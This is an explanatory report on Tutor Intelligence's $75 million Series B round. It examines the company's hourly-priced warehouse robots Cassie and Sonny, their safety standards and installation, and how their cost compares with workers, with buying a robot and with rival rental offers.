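# Tutor Intelligence's $75 million funding round and its robots paid by the hour

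## The November 2026 funding round and the company behind it

Tutor Intelligence, or Tutor for short, is a robotics company in Watertown, Massachusetts. It builds robots that stack boxes and pick goods in factories and warehouses, and it charges customers for the hours the robots work or the items they move. When a robot cannot handle something, a person helps it over the internet. The company calls these people "tutors", but this report calls them "remote operators" to avoid confusion with the company's name.

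On Monday 2 November 2026, Tutor announced that it had raised $75 million in what it calls a Series B round. The American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) led the round, and two earlier backers, Union Square Ventures and Neo, also invested. Dina (2026) reported in *Tutor Intelligence raises $75M from a16z for robots paid by the hour*, based on the company's statement that day, that the money will pay for training Tutor's robot foundation model (the software that turns what a robot's cameras see into movements) and for building and deploying its two robots. Cassie, a large single-armed machine, moves boxes, and Sonny, which has two arms, handles single items. "We can hardly build robots fast enough," said Josh Gruenstein, the co-founder and chief executive.

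Customers who hire Cassie pay by the hour, at $14 to $18 according to The Robot Report in May 2026. Unlike an ordinary manufacturer, Tutor therefore has to pay for each machine long before the fees cover its cost, which explains much of the company's need for capital. TrustList's *Tutor Intelligence raises $75M Series B for warehouse robot fleets* found that Tutor's website also offers an outright sale with an annual service plan, so Dina's report that customers do not buy the robots at all seems slightly too strong. Hiring is still the offer that the company promotes.

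### What a Series B is, and what came before it

Young companies usually sell shares to investors in a series of rounds. A seed round pays for testing whether the product works, a Series A for turning it into a business, and a Series B for expanding a business that already has customers. These labels are a custom that nobody enforces. TrustList noticed that the news site SiliconANGLE had called the November round a Series A, but Tutor had closed its Series A eleven months earlier, so the company's own label is correct.

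The lead investor negotiates the share price and main terms with the company, and the other investors join on those terms. It usually invests the most money and often takes a board seat. Union Square Ventures and Neo already owned part of Tutor, so they had reason to welcome a high price. Andreessen Horowitz does not appear among the investors in the earlier rounds, so its decision to lead is better evidence of Tutor's prospects than their support. That evidence is still modest, because a venture capital firm expects many of its investments to fail and a few to make up for the losses. It can sensibly back a company whose robots do not yet do everything the company advertises.

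On 1 December 2025, Tutor Intelligence announced a $34 million Series A led by Union Square Ventures and put its total funding at $42 million. Adding the $75 million round gives $117 million, which matches the total the company announced in November 2026. The new round makes up nearly two thirds of that total.

Subtracting the Series A from the $42 million leaves $8 million for all earlier funding. Neo led the seed round, but Exa's *How Much Did Tutor Intelligence Raise?* (2026), an automatically compiled funding page, gives no separate amount or date for it. The page also lists three further investors (Argo, E14 Fund and 8090 Industries) without tying them to any round, so the seed round may have been smaller than $8 million. Accounts of the Series A differ on a minor point, with the company's statement listing Fundomo as a participant and Gruenstein calling it a co-lead in *Tutor $34M Series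 A*, a letter about the round.

### The work, and why robots have mostly done one job

Goods leave most factories in boxes on pallets, the flat platforms that a forklift can lift. Stacking the boxes so that the load survives the journey is called palletizing, and unstacking them at the other end is depalletizing. The work is heavy and repetitive. Cassie did only this work when Gruenstein described the robot to the trade publication Automated Warehouse for *Tutor Intelligence gets Series A to scale warehouse robot fleet* in December 2025. It palletized at the end of a production line and depalletized at the beginning, always from a fixed spot.

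Picking means grasping one object and putting it where it belongs. The object can be a whole box, known in the trade as a "case", or a single item such as a lipstick or a toy, known as an "each". Tutor can bill by the pick. Single items are generally harder for a robot than cases because they lie jumbled in bins and may be soft, shiny or see-through. A robot that stacks cases well may be useless for picking single items.

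Variety makes both jobs harder. Warehouses measure it in SKUs, or stock-keeping units, each of which is one product in one type of packaging. A cereal sold in two box sizes is two SKUs, and the boxes differ in weight and in how they stack. A contract packer that fills orders for several brands may switch SKUs many times a week. Tutor said in December 2025 that its robots were handling "virtually any SKU" in live production, but it did not publish a test with the claim.

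A conventional factory robot handles such changes poorly. Engineers program it to move through a set sequence of positions, which it repeats accurately as long as every box is the expected size and arrives in the expected place. This is worth the money on a line that makes one product for years, but elsewhere the engineering can cost more than the labor it saves. Gruenstein told Automated Warehouse that the normal installation is "a million-dollar project" that takes many months of engineering for one exact task. Union Square Ventures' *Rapidly deployed robots at industrial scale*, an essay on why the firm invested, puts the time at years. Gruenstein and the firm are both promoting an alternative, so their figures probably describe the expensive end of the market.

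American businesses installed 38,000 robots in 2025, and roughly nine in ten US factories and warehouses have none, according to TrustList's summary of Gruenstein's post "Tutor Intelligence and the next age of machines". Gruenstein reads this as demand that older robots could not meet. That is surely true of some sites, but many others may be too small, or their work too irregular, to keep any robot busy, however good its software. The figures do not separate the two groups. Other companies see the same opening, and TrustList describes warehouse picking and palletizing as one of the most crowded areas of commercial robotics.

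Instead of fixed programming, Tutor uses a robot foundation model, a large neural network that developers train on many robot tasks and then adapt to particular ones. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a 2026 review of robot capabilities, finds that such models have become the default for robot manipulation, meaning work with hands or grippers. One common type, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and a written instruction ("move the boxes from the belt to the pallet") and outputs movements. The model computes a grasp from the images, so engineers don't have to specify in advance where the box will be.

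Epoch AI found that developers had tuned the robots in most demonstrations for specific tasks and settings, and it advises against assuming that a skill will transfer to other jobs unless someone has shown that it does. A warehouse manager can therefore learn from the phrase "foundation model" how Tutor builds its software, but very little about whether Cassie can stack that warehouse's boxes.

The last idea is teleoperation, in which a person directly controls a robot from a distance. It has long been used in bomb disposal and deep-sea work, and it doesn't need a sophisticated model because the person supplies the skill. Tutor's remote operators free robots that get stuck, and the model can then learn from the record of what the operators did.

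### From an MIT laboratory to a New Jersey factory

Gruenstein and his co-founder, Alon Kosowsky-Sachs, met as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Both had built robots as a hobby for years. Gruenstein recalls in his letter that he first knew Kosowsky-Sachs as the student with the homemade Segway. He also writes that his own basement welding had more than once shut down the elevators in his childhood apartment building. In 2020, Gruenstein joined Kosowsky-Sachs in an MIT laboratory that applied deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, to robots.

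Much of that field was then working on reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error which movements earn a reward. Gruenstein told Automated Warehouse that he had grown jaded about it, because eight billion people already knew how to pick things up and it seemed wasteful to have robots discover the skill from nothing. His master's thesis was on the "sim-to-real gap", the drop in performance when a robot trained in a computer simulation has to handle real objects. Working on it convinced him that there was no cheap substitute for data from physical machines.

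Nobody had such data in quantity. Researchers on language and vision could draw on enormous existing stores of text and pictures, but Gruenstein reckoned that a comparable record of robot movements would cost "millions, if not billions" to collect. The founders planned to have robots do useful work, so that customers would in effect pay for the collection. Better models would then win more work for more robots, a cycle the company calls its flywheel. No university project could have run a fleet of that size. The two founders incorporated the company in February 2021, according to TrustList.

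Tutor's first robot in the field went to a customer in New Jersey. Union Square Ventures describes a factory packaging cosmetics and Gruenstein describes a perfume company, presumably the same place. "That robot was 0% autonomous," Gruenstein told Automated Warehouse. A remote operator controlled every movement, so the robot moved labor to another building rather than saving it, and may have added some. Still, the customer's goods got packed and Tutor got its first production data.

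Union Square Ventures writes that the robot was running autonomously a few months later, and treats this as proof of an early decision to "commercialize immediately". But in December 2025 Gruenstein dated the pilot to "two or three years back", meaning late 2022 or late 2023. That was just under two or just under three years after the company was founded, which is respectable for a robotics start-up but hardly immediate. The investor also does not say how often people still had to step in once the robot was "autonomous". At least two years after the pilot, Gruenstein was still describing a staff of remote operators on call for any robot in an unfamiliar situation.

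By the time of the Series A, the company had between 50 and 60-odd employees, including engineers, technicians and data labelers, and was assembling its robots in Watertown. Accounts of what the robots did then differ somewhat. Union Square Ventures described single-arm robots doing "pick, pack, and assembly tasks". Gruenstein spoke of one product, Cassie, and of cases, and Automated Warehouse noted that he did not specify whether Tutor was picking single items yet. His account is probably the safer guide, since it is narrower and he was the one selling the robot.

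Dotson (2026), in *Tutor Intelligence launches second-generation intelligent warehouse robotics*, reported the launch of new machines that widened Tutor's range on 16 September. The new Cassie has a wheeled base, so it can move around a warehouse. Sonny, which *Tutor Intelligence Raised $34M for Warehouse Robots That Learn on the Job* (2026) describes as a "semi-humanoid", works among shelves and moves small items between bins. The funding announcement came less than seven weeks after that launch, so most of the experience Tutor can cite must come from the older, stationary Cassie, while much of the new money will go into machines with a far shorter record.

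### The figures Tutor has kept back

Tutor did not disclose its valuation, the price that the investors put on the whole company, so outsiders cannot tell how large a share the $75 million bought. As hypothetical examples, the company would be worth $300 million after the round if the new investors took a quarter of it, and $750 million if they took a tenth. The difference matters mostly to the investors, who would need a much larger business to justify the higher price.

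Tutor Intelligence has also not disclosed its revenue. That omission matters more to customers, who would want to know whether the company could keep operating without another funding round.

Dina notes that Tutor did not say how many robots it runs today. The company said its robots work in almost four times as many facilities as a year earlier, and that it expects to have more than 1,000 under contract by the end of 2027. That growth could mean an increase from about three sites to twelve, or from about 100 to 400. In December 2025, Tutor Intelligence wrote that its fleet had logged "tens of thousands of hours" of production work. If that means 20,000 to 100,000 hours, and a robot on a single shift works 2,000 hours a year, the fleet's total work up to then would be 10 to 50 robot-years. This estimate is rough, and two-shift working would lower it further, but it seems slightly at odds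 with Gruenstein's remark that month that the company operated "quite a large fleet".

The number of customers is missing too. Tutor describes them by rank, as a Fortune 50 supply chain network, several Fortune 500 packaged food companies, and unnamed leaders in toys and beauty. If a buyer could verify these descriptions, they would be good evidence that large companies find the robots worth having, but they would not show how widely the business is spread among customers. A count of facilities cannot show that either, because one very large customer with many warehouses could account for most of the sites and most of the growth.

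## Choosing a task for the robots and installing them

Buyers can judge Cassie, Tutor's box-stacking robot, fairly well in advance because some paying customers have publicly described its results. They mostly can't do this for Sonny, the robot meant for packing single items such as lipsticks. Sonny was still learning to pick up such items in the spring of 2026, and there is little evidence that it now earns money.

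### Cassie, the box mover

Cassie's single arm holds each box with a vacuum gripper. A November 2026 SiliconANGLE article, which appears in *Tutor Intelligence*, a company profile on the jobs site Simplify, described the gripper as designed for more than 50 pounds. Demaitre (2026), in *Tutor Intelligence builds Data Factory to train robot AI*, put the limit at 50 pounds (about 23 kg), which is the safer figure to plan with.

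The robot weighs about 2,000 pounds, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive, which reported on a tour of Tutor's headquarters in April 2026. That is heavy enough for floor strength to matter on a mezzanine or an old timber floor. The figure predates the current model, so a buyer should ask for that model's weight.

The wheeled Cassie of September 2026 can also tug thousands of pounds, according to Dotson, which should let it move loaded pallets as well as fill them. Tutor showed its latest version of Cassie at a trade fair in April, and Demaitre wrote in May that the robot could move from station to station, so Tutor probably demonstrated the mobile robot some months before the formal launch.

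Published top speeds vary. Pulp Paper News' *Flexible cobot offers automation without upfront investment*, an undated, apparently older trade fair preview, gave up to 10 cycles a minute with cases of roughly 15 to 30 pounds. Demaitre gave 14 cases a minute in May 2026, and SiliconANGLE gave 18 items in November, "depending on the package type". If each cycle moves one case, these rates come to 600, 840 and 1,080 cases an hour, the highest of which leaves the robot 3.3 seconds per box. Without knowing which boxes Tutor used, a buyer cannot tell how much of the increase came from a faster robot rather than lighter boxes or shorter reaches.

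### What Sonny does now

Sonny has two arms partly for speed. In *Want to see 100 humanoid robots learning how to work?*, Gruenstein told the podcaster John Koetsier that a single arm struggles to keep pace at jobs people do with both hands. Most of the robots Koetsier saw were still using their hands alternately. They had simple, flexible grippers and four cameras, one on the head, one on the chest and one on each hand. The hand cameras help when the robot reaches into a dark bin. By November, SiliconANGLE was describing cameras that measure depth, which helps the robot find an item on a shelf.

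Tutor has changed the job it intends Sonny to do. In February 2026, in a supplier's text published by Healthcare Packaging, the company presented Sonny as research into case packing, or putting products into shipping boxes. In April the robots were practising on hand lotion bottles, sponges and packets of fruit snacks. Since September the company has described a wheeled robot that takes small items from warehouse shelves, and it hopes to add assembly and equipment maintenance later.

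Most of the robots at the training site failed at their tasks when Manufacturing Dive's reporter visited in April. They had been running for only a few days and stood on fixed boxes. Koetsier also found them "mostly failing" in *Inside the Largest Humanoid Robot Data Factory in the United States*. Gruenstein told Koetsier that customers would not be getting "these robots quite yet", and in May he hoped to start pilots by the end of the year.

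Dotson's September report called Sonny "fully deployable". That would be quick progress in five months, but it doesn't show that any customer was using the robot. Dina went further in November and wrote that both robots work in American factories and warehouses. The goods in that report (cereal, sweets, cosmetics, toys) don't confirm that Sonny is in use, because Cassie can move all of them in boxes. Another article that Simplify reprints noted that Tutor's funding announcement named no customers and gave no task counts or operating hours.

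The food maker BetterBody Foods, which already used Cassie, told Manufacturing Dive in April that it hoped to add Sonny robots once they were ready. Some customers may have them by now, but Sonny is best treated as a robot still being tested, and buyers should see it handle their own products before planning any work around it.

### From signing to the first pallet

In December 2025, Tutor promised to deliver robots 30 days after a customer signs, according to IMPO's *Tutor Intelligence Raises $34 Million to Scale Its AI-Powered Fleet*. The company has since launched new models, and Gruenstein says it can hardly build robots fast enough. If that's true, 30 days may now be optimistic, so a buyer should get a delivery date in writing.

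The customer can use the wait to prepare the site. Jeff Pulley, a facility manager at BetterBody Foods, told Demaitre that the hardest part was the electrical work and the "airdrop", a pipe that brings compressed air down from the building's supply. Many vacuum grippers use compressed air to create suction. After that work, with Tutor's team on site, the robot was running within a few hours. ProSource's trade directory entry, *Tutor Intelligence, Inc*, advertises "no permanent installation", which is fair if the pipes and wiring are excluded.

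BetterBody's robots arrived in July 2025, so they were presumably the stationary kind. Anyone hiring the wheeled Cassie should ask whether it needs air and mains power at every station, and how long it can run on a battery. The site also needs reliable internet wherever the robot will work, because all of Tutor's robots connect to Amazon's cloud service and remote operators can't help a robot that is offline. In a steel building with patchy wireless coverage, improving the coverage could take longer than the wiring.

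Once the robot is in place, a worker sets up the job on a tablet. According to Demaitre, the worker does not write code or set waypoints, the positions an engineer records one by one for a conventional robot. The software still has to learn how the customer wants its pallets built, since this varies between factories. Cassie can also take signals from other sensors on the line, such as one that detects a waiting box.

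Tutor estimates that a robot can start production within one to two days of delivery, but reaching full speed on every product may take longer. Productiv, which assembles kits of goods for other firms, still needed a day to program a new SKU, down from five.

After installation, Tutor sends software updates over the internet, every two weeks as of December 2025. Gruenstein told Automated Warehouse that the updates let each customer's robots use what robots at other sites have learned. An update can improve a robot without a technician's visit, but it might also change how the robot handles a box it previously handled well, so it makes sense for a supervisor to watch the first few pallets after each update.

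A conventional project usually goes through a systems integrator, a firm that designs and installs automation using other companies' machines. The integrator surveys the line, designs a work cell, chooses or builds a gripper, programs the movements, tests them and puts up fencing. Much of this work must be done before the robot moves any saleable boxes. Gruenstein pointed out in a text that Tutor supplied to ProFood World that new SKUs can require the engineers to return.

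The contrast is real, but Gruenstein's figure of a million dollars exaggerates it for simple jobs. Productiv's chief financial officer, Paul Baker, told Demaitre that his company had wanted to avoid spending $150,000. An integrator can also do work that doesn't fit into a two-day installation, such as connecting the robot to conveyors, wrapping machines and warehouse software, and can take responsibility for the speed of the whole line. A factory that needs all this may still need an integrator, whichever robot it hires.

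### Working near people

Industrial robots have traditionally worked behind fences because a fast arm that cannot detect people can kill them. Pulp Paper News reported that Tutor's robot can work beside people without an enclosure. As grounds for this kind of claim, Demaitre mentioned zones that the robot monitors with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and compliance with ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 international specification for robots that share space with workers.

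Zones keep people and the moving arm apart. Typically the robot slows when someone enters an outer zone and stops when they enter an inner one. The inner zone has to be deep enough for the robot to stop before the person can reach it. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 meters per second and the robot takes half a second to detect them and stop. The person covers 0.8 meters in that time. If the arm travels another 0.5 meters toward them while braking, and the installer adds 0.2 meters for sensor error, the inner zone must extend 1.5 meters beyond the arm's reach. A faster arm or a heavier box lengthens the braking distance, so it needs a deeper zone.

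ISO/TS 15066 also allows a robot to touch people if the contact stays within maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body. The force limits are lower for the face than for the hand. Limits are stricter when the robot could trap a body part than when the person can recoil. Pressure has its own limit because a corner does more harm than a flat panel pushed equally hard. The installer uses these limits to calculate the robot's highest safe speed.

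This approach suits a light arm carrying light parts. A 50-pound box moving fast enough for 14 cases a minute would probably hit a person far too hard, so at full speed Cassie almost certainly depends on its zones. A busy walkway beside the robot will reduce output, because the robot has to slow down or stop whenever someone comes too close.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition now includes the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. One part covers the robot as supplied, and the other covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the load and the surroundings. A certificate for the robot alone therefore cannot show that Cassie is safe beside a particular conveyor. Someone has to assess the risks at that station, ideally before delivery, and the buyer should ask who will do it and whether they will use the 2025 edition.

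Wheels add the risk that the whole machine will hit someone. Boston Dynamics (2023) listed a separate American standard, ANSI/RIA R15.08, for Stretch, its mobile box-handling robot. A buyer should ask Tutor whether the new Cassie meets it too.

### Does the task suit the robot?

Boston Dynamics (2026) publishes specifications for its Stretch robot. Stretch handles rectangular cardboard boxes of up to 50 pounds, with taped or glued flaps and no more than ordinary wear. It works between 41 and 113°F, and its base measures 40 by 48 inches, the size of a standard American pallet. A buyer should request the same information from Tutor about Cassie, whose limits may differ.

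**Box weight.** Whether a task suits the robot depends on the heaviest box, not the average one. If one product in twenty weighs 60 pounds, a person has to stay nearby to lift it, and much of the saving disappears. Buyers may also want to ask for the speed at the heaviest weight, since top speeds usually come from easier boxes.

For suction to work, packaging needs a fairly smooth, airtight surface that can bear the weight of the contents. Closed cardboard boxes are usually fine. Open trays, loose plastic film and paper sacks are harder to lift, and a box with a weak lid may tear. Pulley told Demaitre that Cassie can straighten boxes and build on a skewed pallet, so slight misalignment need not rule out the robot. Food plants that hose down their equipment should ask for the washable version.

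Tutor's method has the greatest advantage where products change often but come in similar boxes. A conventional palletizer may be faster on a line that packs one product all year.

**Line speed.** The buyer should compare the robot's sustained speed, including the time it takes to change pallets, with the line's speed in its busiest hour. For example, a robot that places 14 boxes a minute fills a 60-box pallet in about 4.3 minutes. If it then waits two minutes for an empty pallet, its average falls to about 9.5 boxes a minute. A second pallet position would avoid most of that loss.

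The station needs floor space for the robot, the pallets, the safety zones and a forklift. Together these can take up several times the area of the robot alone.

A robot with a full shift of steady stacking can free a worker for other things, but one used for an hour here and there usually can't, because the same person still has to be present for the rest of the day. A wheeled Cassie could combine several short jobs if they don't all fall at the same time.

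The table applies these tests to two hypothetical sites.

| Test | Contract packer of snacks | Water bottler |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest box | 30 pounds | 35 pounds |
| Packaging | Taped cardboard boxes | Bottles in loose plastic film |
| Variety | 40 SKUs, several changes a day | One SKU all year |
| Busiest hour | 8 boxes a minute | 25 packs a minute |
| Floor space | Open area at the end of the line | Narrow aisle with forklift traffic |
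| Hours of use | Two shifts | Three shifts |

The snack packer is a good candidate for Cassie. Its boxes are well under the weight limit, and the line runs slowly enough to leave time for pallet changes and occasional stoppages. Its frequent product changes would make conventional automation expensive.

A conventional palletizer built for film-wrapped packs is the better choice for the bottler, although a salesperson for the robots might well be interested, since the bottler has more hours of work and its packs are light enough. The line runs faster than even the 18 items a minute reported in November, the gripper may not be able to handle the film, and passing forklifts would keep triggering the safety zones. Two robots might keep up, if the aisle had room for them, but the bottler would still be paying for adaptability it doesn't need.

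## Working out what an hour of robot work costs

At Tutor's published prices, an hour of Cassie's work costs about half to two thirds as much as an hour of an American warehouse worker's. For a site that runs one shift a day, hiring the robot should also be cheaper than buying a $150,000 palletizer. Buying becomes cheaper at around 3,000 hours of work a year. The saving on labor can disappear if someone has to stand near the robot for much of the shift.

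### Prices and terms

Tutor quoted $14 to $18 an hour for Cassie in May 2026, and that price still seems to hold. On 3 November, the day after the funding announcement, TrustList found that the company's website listed a starting price of $14 an hour for both robots. Customers could pay by the hour or by the pick, on monthly terms that included support and model updates. Dina reports that Tutor also handles deployment and maintenance and requires no upfront purchase or long-term contract. Sonny's price is hard to rely on while there is so little evidence of paying customers.

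A starting price is only a minimum, and Tutor has not published what raises a customer's rate from $14 to $18. Gruenstein declined to discuss Cassie's cost in detail when Manufacturing Dive visited in April. Budgeting for $18 is safer until Tutor makes a firm offer.

Tutor Intelligence used to call this arrangement "Robots as a Service" (RaaS), and the phrase was still on its home page in January 2026. By May, the company had switched to the term "usage-based pricing" because RaaS "often has hidden catches", Gruenstein told Demaitre. He didn't list the catches, but the usual ones are a contract of several years and a fee that customers owe whether or not the robot works.

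Formic, which rents palletizing robots to American manufacturers, charges a fixed monthly fee. In February 2026, its *Automate NOW Palletizer Pricing* listed $5,450 a month for a customer who can leave at the end of any month and $3,975 for one who signs for five years. Both fees cover all maintenance and unlimited use. Formic also lets customers leave after any month, so the difference from Tutor's offer is that Formic's customer pays the same whether the month is busy or empty.

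A site running one shift uses a robot for about 167 hours a month, so Formic's monthly fee works out to $33 an hour. To bring that down to Tutor's hourly price, the site would have to use the robot for 303 hours a month if Tutor charges $18, or 389 hours if it charges $14. Either is roughly two shifts.

### From an hourly price to a cost per case

What matters to most warehouses is the cost of each case moved:

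cost per case = hourly price ÷ (60 × cases per minute × share of the hour spent working)

At $14 an hour and 14 cases a minute, with no pauses, the robot moves 840 cases an hour at 1.7 cents each. At $18 an hour and half that output, each case costs 4.3 cents to move. The table adds two examples from the previous section: the robot that waits two minutes for a new pallet after every 60 boxes, and the hypothetical snack packer whose line delivers 8 boxes a minute.

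| Situation | Cases an hour | Cost per case at $14 | Cost per case at $18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed, no pauses | 840 | 1.7 cents | 2.1 cents |
| Top speed, two-minute pallet changes | 573 | 2.4 cents | 3.1 cents |
| Snack packer's line | 480 | 2.9 cents | 3.8 cents |
| Half of top speed | 420 | 3.3 cents | 4.3 cents |

A top speed of 18 items a minute, as reported in November, would not change the snack packer's cost, because Cassie can stack boxes only as fast as they arrive.

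On a fast line, though, the savings have come mainly from speed. The hourly price has risen since 2022, when Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence-Driven, Conveyor-Loading Cobots* listed some earlier Tutor robots, which fed products into wrapping and bagging machines, at $12. In 2025, according to Pulp Paper News, Tutor asked $14 to $18 an hour for a stationary palletizer that ran at up to 10 cycles a minute. Tutor kept that range for the faster Cassie of 2026, so the cost per case at $14 an hour and top speed fell from 2.3 cents to 1.7.

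The last term in the formula depends on what Tutor counts as an hour. An undated supplier listing from Design News gave the older price as $12 "for each hour of cobot uptime", which suggests that Tutor charged whenever the robot was available, even if it wasn't moving. TrustList writes that Tutor bears the cost of an idle robot. That is presumably true of a robot nobody uses on a Sunday, but less clear for one that waits ten minutes while a mechanic clears the conveyor. If the snack packer's line stops for a quarter of every hour and Tutor still charges for that time, the packer's cost at $14 an hour rises from 2.9 to 3.9 cents a case.

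### Against a worker's wage

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hand Laborers and Material Movers* gives a median wage of $18.38 an hour for such workers in May 2025, but that group includes car cleaners and refuse collectors. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* gives $19.35 for people who move freight and stock by hand. A tenth of them earn $15.03 or less, and a tenth earn $26.51 or more.

Employers pay for benefits as well as wages. Private employers spent an average of $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026). Wages made up 70% of that and benefits 30%, according to Rosanes's *One in three employer compensation dollars now goes to benefits*, which draws on the same figures. If the same split holds for warehouse work, a worker earning $19.35 an hour costs the employer about $28 an hour. That estimate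 may be a little high, because low-paid jobs tend to come with smaller benefits. But wages have probably risen since May 2025, and the estimate leaves out the cost of recruiting and training replacements in a trade where many people leave.

The comparison with $14 to $18 looks easy at this point, but it needs two corrections. The robot may be slower than the person it replaces, and it may still take up some of somebody's time. With both included:

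comparable hourly cost = (robot's price + share of a worker's hour still needed × worker's cost) ÷ robot's speed relative to the worker

The second term should include only the extra work the robot creates. A forklift driver has to take away full pallets whether a person or a robot stacks them. If someone now has to feed empty pallets to the robot, set aside crushed boxes and restart it after a stop, all or at least part of that person's pay is a new cost.

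Suppose the worker costs $28 an hour. A robot priced at $14 an hour that works as fast as the worker and needs six minutes of help an hour costs $16.80 in total, which is 40% less. One priced at $18 that needs 15 minutes of help costs $25, which is 11% less. If that second robot works at only 80% of the worker's speed, matching an hour of the worker's output costs $31.25, so keeping the worker is cheaper.

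There is some evidence that speed is not a problem for Cassie. Paul Baker, the finance chief at Productiv, told Manufacturing Dive that the robot at the firm's Dallas warehouse performs at or above a human level. Productiv was also testing about 15 other robots on jobs that need more dexterity, and those were slower than people. Baker told Demaitre that Cassie was "profitable from Day 1", but did not say which costs he had counted.

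The help a robot needs from staff on the floor is easier to overlook. In January, the savings calculator on Tutor's home page had fields for the number of stations, the weekly hours, the full cost of a worker and the current number of people at each station, but none for the number of people still needed afterwards. A buyer using such a calculator should enter only the hours the robot will free.

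Local pay can also change whether the robot saves money. At the tenth-percentile wage, a worker costs about $21.50 an hour by the same method, so a robot that costs $18 an hour and needs ten minutes of help each hour saves nothing. The robot compares best with overtime. American law generally requires time and a half after 40 hours a week, which brings the median wage alone to $29 an hour.

### BetterBody Foods' 36 percent

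BetterBody Foods, which has two of Tutor's robots in Utah and one in Massachusetts, is the only customer to have published a specific saving. Jeff Pulley, the facility manager, told Manufacturing Dive in April 2026 that the company had saved 36% compared with the cost of a worker who would normally load and unload the pallets. By then it had been using the robots for about nine months.

Pulley gave neither the wage nor the robot's price, but the percentage lets us estimate the ratio between them. If one robot replaces one worker hour for hour, and the robot's bill is the only new cost, then the bill is 64% of what the worker cost. A robot price of $14 an hour would mean the worker cost about $22 an hour, and $18 would mean about $28.

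The second figure fits the national data well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median pay for hand laborers in manufacturing at $41,370 a year, or about $28 an hour once benefits are added. But a $14 robot would fit too, if Pulley counted the cost of the human help it needs. A 36% saving on a $28 worker means a total cost of about $18 an hour, which leaves nearly $4 for that help, enough to pay for about eight minutes of a worker's time.

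The 36% saving is believable and roughly matches what the published prices would predict. But the figure comes from one manager of three robots, speaking at an event that Tutor hosted. BetterBody's plan to add three more Cassie robots over the following year and a half is perhaps better evidence, since a company has little reason to double its fleet if the saving isn't real. The percentage applies only to the cost of stacking boxes, which may be a small part of another plant's payroll.

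### Renting against buying

Productiv had wanted to avoid spending $150,000 and found $14 an hour competitive. Baker did not say what the $150,000 would have bought. *Robotic palletizing cost*, a 2026 price guide from the robot maker Standard Bots, lists entry-level packages with a collaborative robot (one designed to work near people) at $60,000 to $160,000, so $150,000 is near the top of the range for a simple system. Large custom installations can cost more than $500,000.

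At $14 an hour, $150,000 pays for about 10,700 hours of Cassie. If each shift is 2,000 hours a year, that is a little over five years at one shift a day, or under two years at three shifts a day. At $18 an hour, it pays for about 8,300 hours.

This makes buying look better than it is, because an owner also has to maintain and finance the robot. If the system lasts five years and is then worth nothing, maintenance costs 8% of the price each year, and the owner pays 8% interest on an average of half the price, the yearly cost is $48,000. That is made up of $30,000 for the machine, $12,000 for maintenance and $6,000 for interest. The table divides such yearly totals by the hours worked. It treats maintenance as fixed, which understates the hourly cost for an owner who runs three shifts.

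| Arrangement | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor, by the hour | $14–18 | $14–18 | $14–18 |
| Formic, month to month | $33 | $16 | $11 |
| Formic, five-year agreement | $24 | $12 | $8 |
| Owning a $150,000 system | $24 | $12 | $8 |
| Owning a $60,000 system | $10 | $5 | $3 |

Owning the $150,000 system becomes cheaper than Tutor's $18 hourly price at about 2,700 hours a year and cheaper than its $14 price at about 3,400. The estimated cost of owning is almost the same as Formic's five-year fee, which suggests that the assumptions are roughly right. If the system lasted as long as ten years, owning it and running it for one shift would cost about $16.50 an hour, which is within Tutor's range.

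The $60,000 system may be the best choice for a slow line with a few unchanging products. But Formic rates its collaborative palletizers at no more than 6 cases a minute and 40 pounds. At 6 cases a minute, the $60,000 system costs 2.7 cents a case on one shift, more than Cassie does at $14 an hour and full speed. It also couldn't keep up with the snack packer's 8 boxes a minute. With 40 SKUs and several changes a day, the packer would also have to include the cost of programming each new product.

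The same arithmetic explains why published estimates of a robot's hourly cost vary so much. In *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, Minevich (2026) traces the lowest figure to a calculation that covers only energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, not the price of the machine. In his own example, a $90,000 industrial robot that lasts five years costs about $9 an hour on one shift, or perhaps $12 with maintenance and other expenses. If the robot works only half the time, the $9 becomes $18.

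More expensive robots have to work even more hours to cost less than a person. Agility Robotics, which makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit, told investors that its next model would cost roughly $400,000 over five years. By Minevich's arithmetic, that comes to about $40 an hour on one shift and $20 on two. Agility puts the full cost of a worker at $30 an hour, so the robot is cheaper only if it works more than about 2,700 hours a year. When a customer hires Cassie by the hour, Tutor bears the risk that the robot will work too few hours to cover its cost.

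Tutor will also sell its robots outright with an annual service plan, but TrustList reports no price for the robots or the plan. The plan could matter more than the purchase price, because a Cassie whose owner stopped paying for updates and remote operators might soon be worth much less than the owner paid for it.

### Who pays when the robot stands still

The tables so far assume a robot with steady work. In practice, orders stop, lines jam and robots break down, and who bears the loss depends on how the customer pays for the robot.

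| What happens | By the hour | By the pick | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot works slowly | Customer | Tutor | Owner |
| The line stops for ten minutes | Probably the customer | Tutor | Owner |
| There is no work for a month | Tutor | Tutor | Owner |
| The robot needs a repair | Tutor | Tutor | Owner, unless a service plan covers it |
| The line loses output during the repair | Customer | Customer | Owner |

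This is how the published terms should work, but a minimum monthly bill could leave the customer paying for much of the robot's idle time. A buyer should ask whether there is one before comparing prices.

A toy packer that runs two shifts for the four months before Christmas, and needs no robot for the rest of the year, would use about 1,330 robot hours. Tutor would charge $18,700 to $24,000 for those hours, and four months at Formic's monthly rate would cost $21,800. If the packer owned the robot, it would still pay most of the $48,000. But many customers want robots in the same months, so a packer that returns its robot in January may not get one in September.

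A breakdown costs more than the repair because workers are paid while they wait. If a stopped robot holds up five people at $28 an hour, the customer loses $140 of labor each hour and saves at most $18 in robot fees. Even a plan with free repairs can therefore be expensive if the robot fails often. Formic's *Robotic Palletizers* advertises contracted guarantees on performance and uptime, and a buyer could reasonably ask Tutor for the same.

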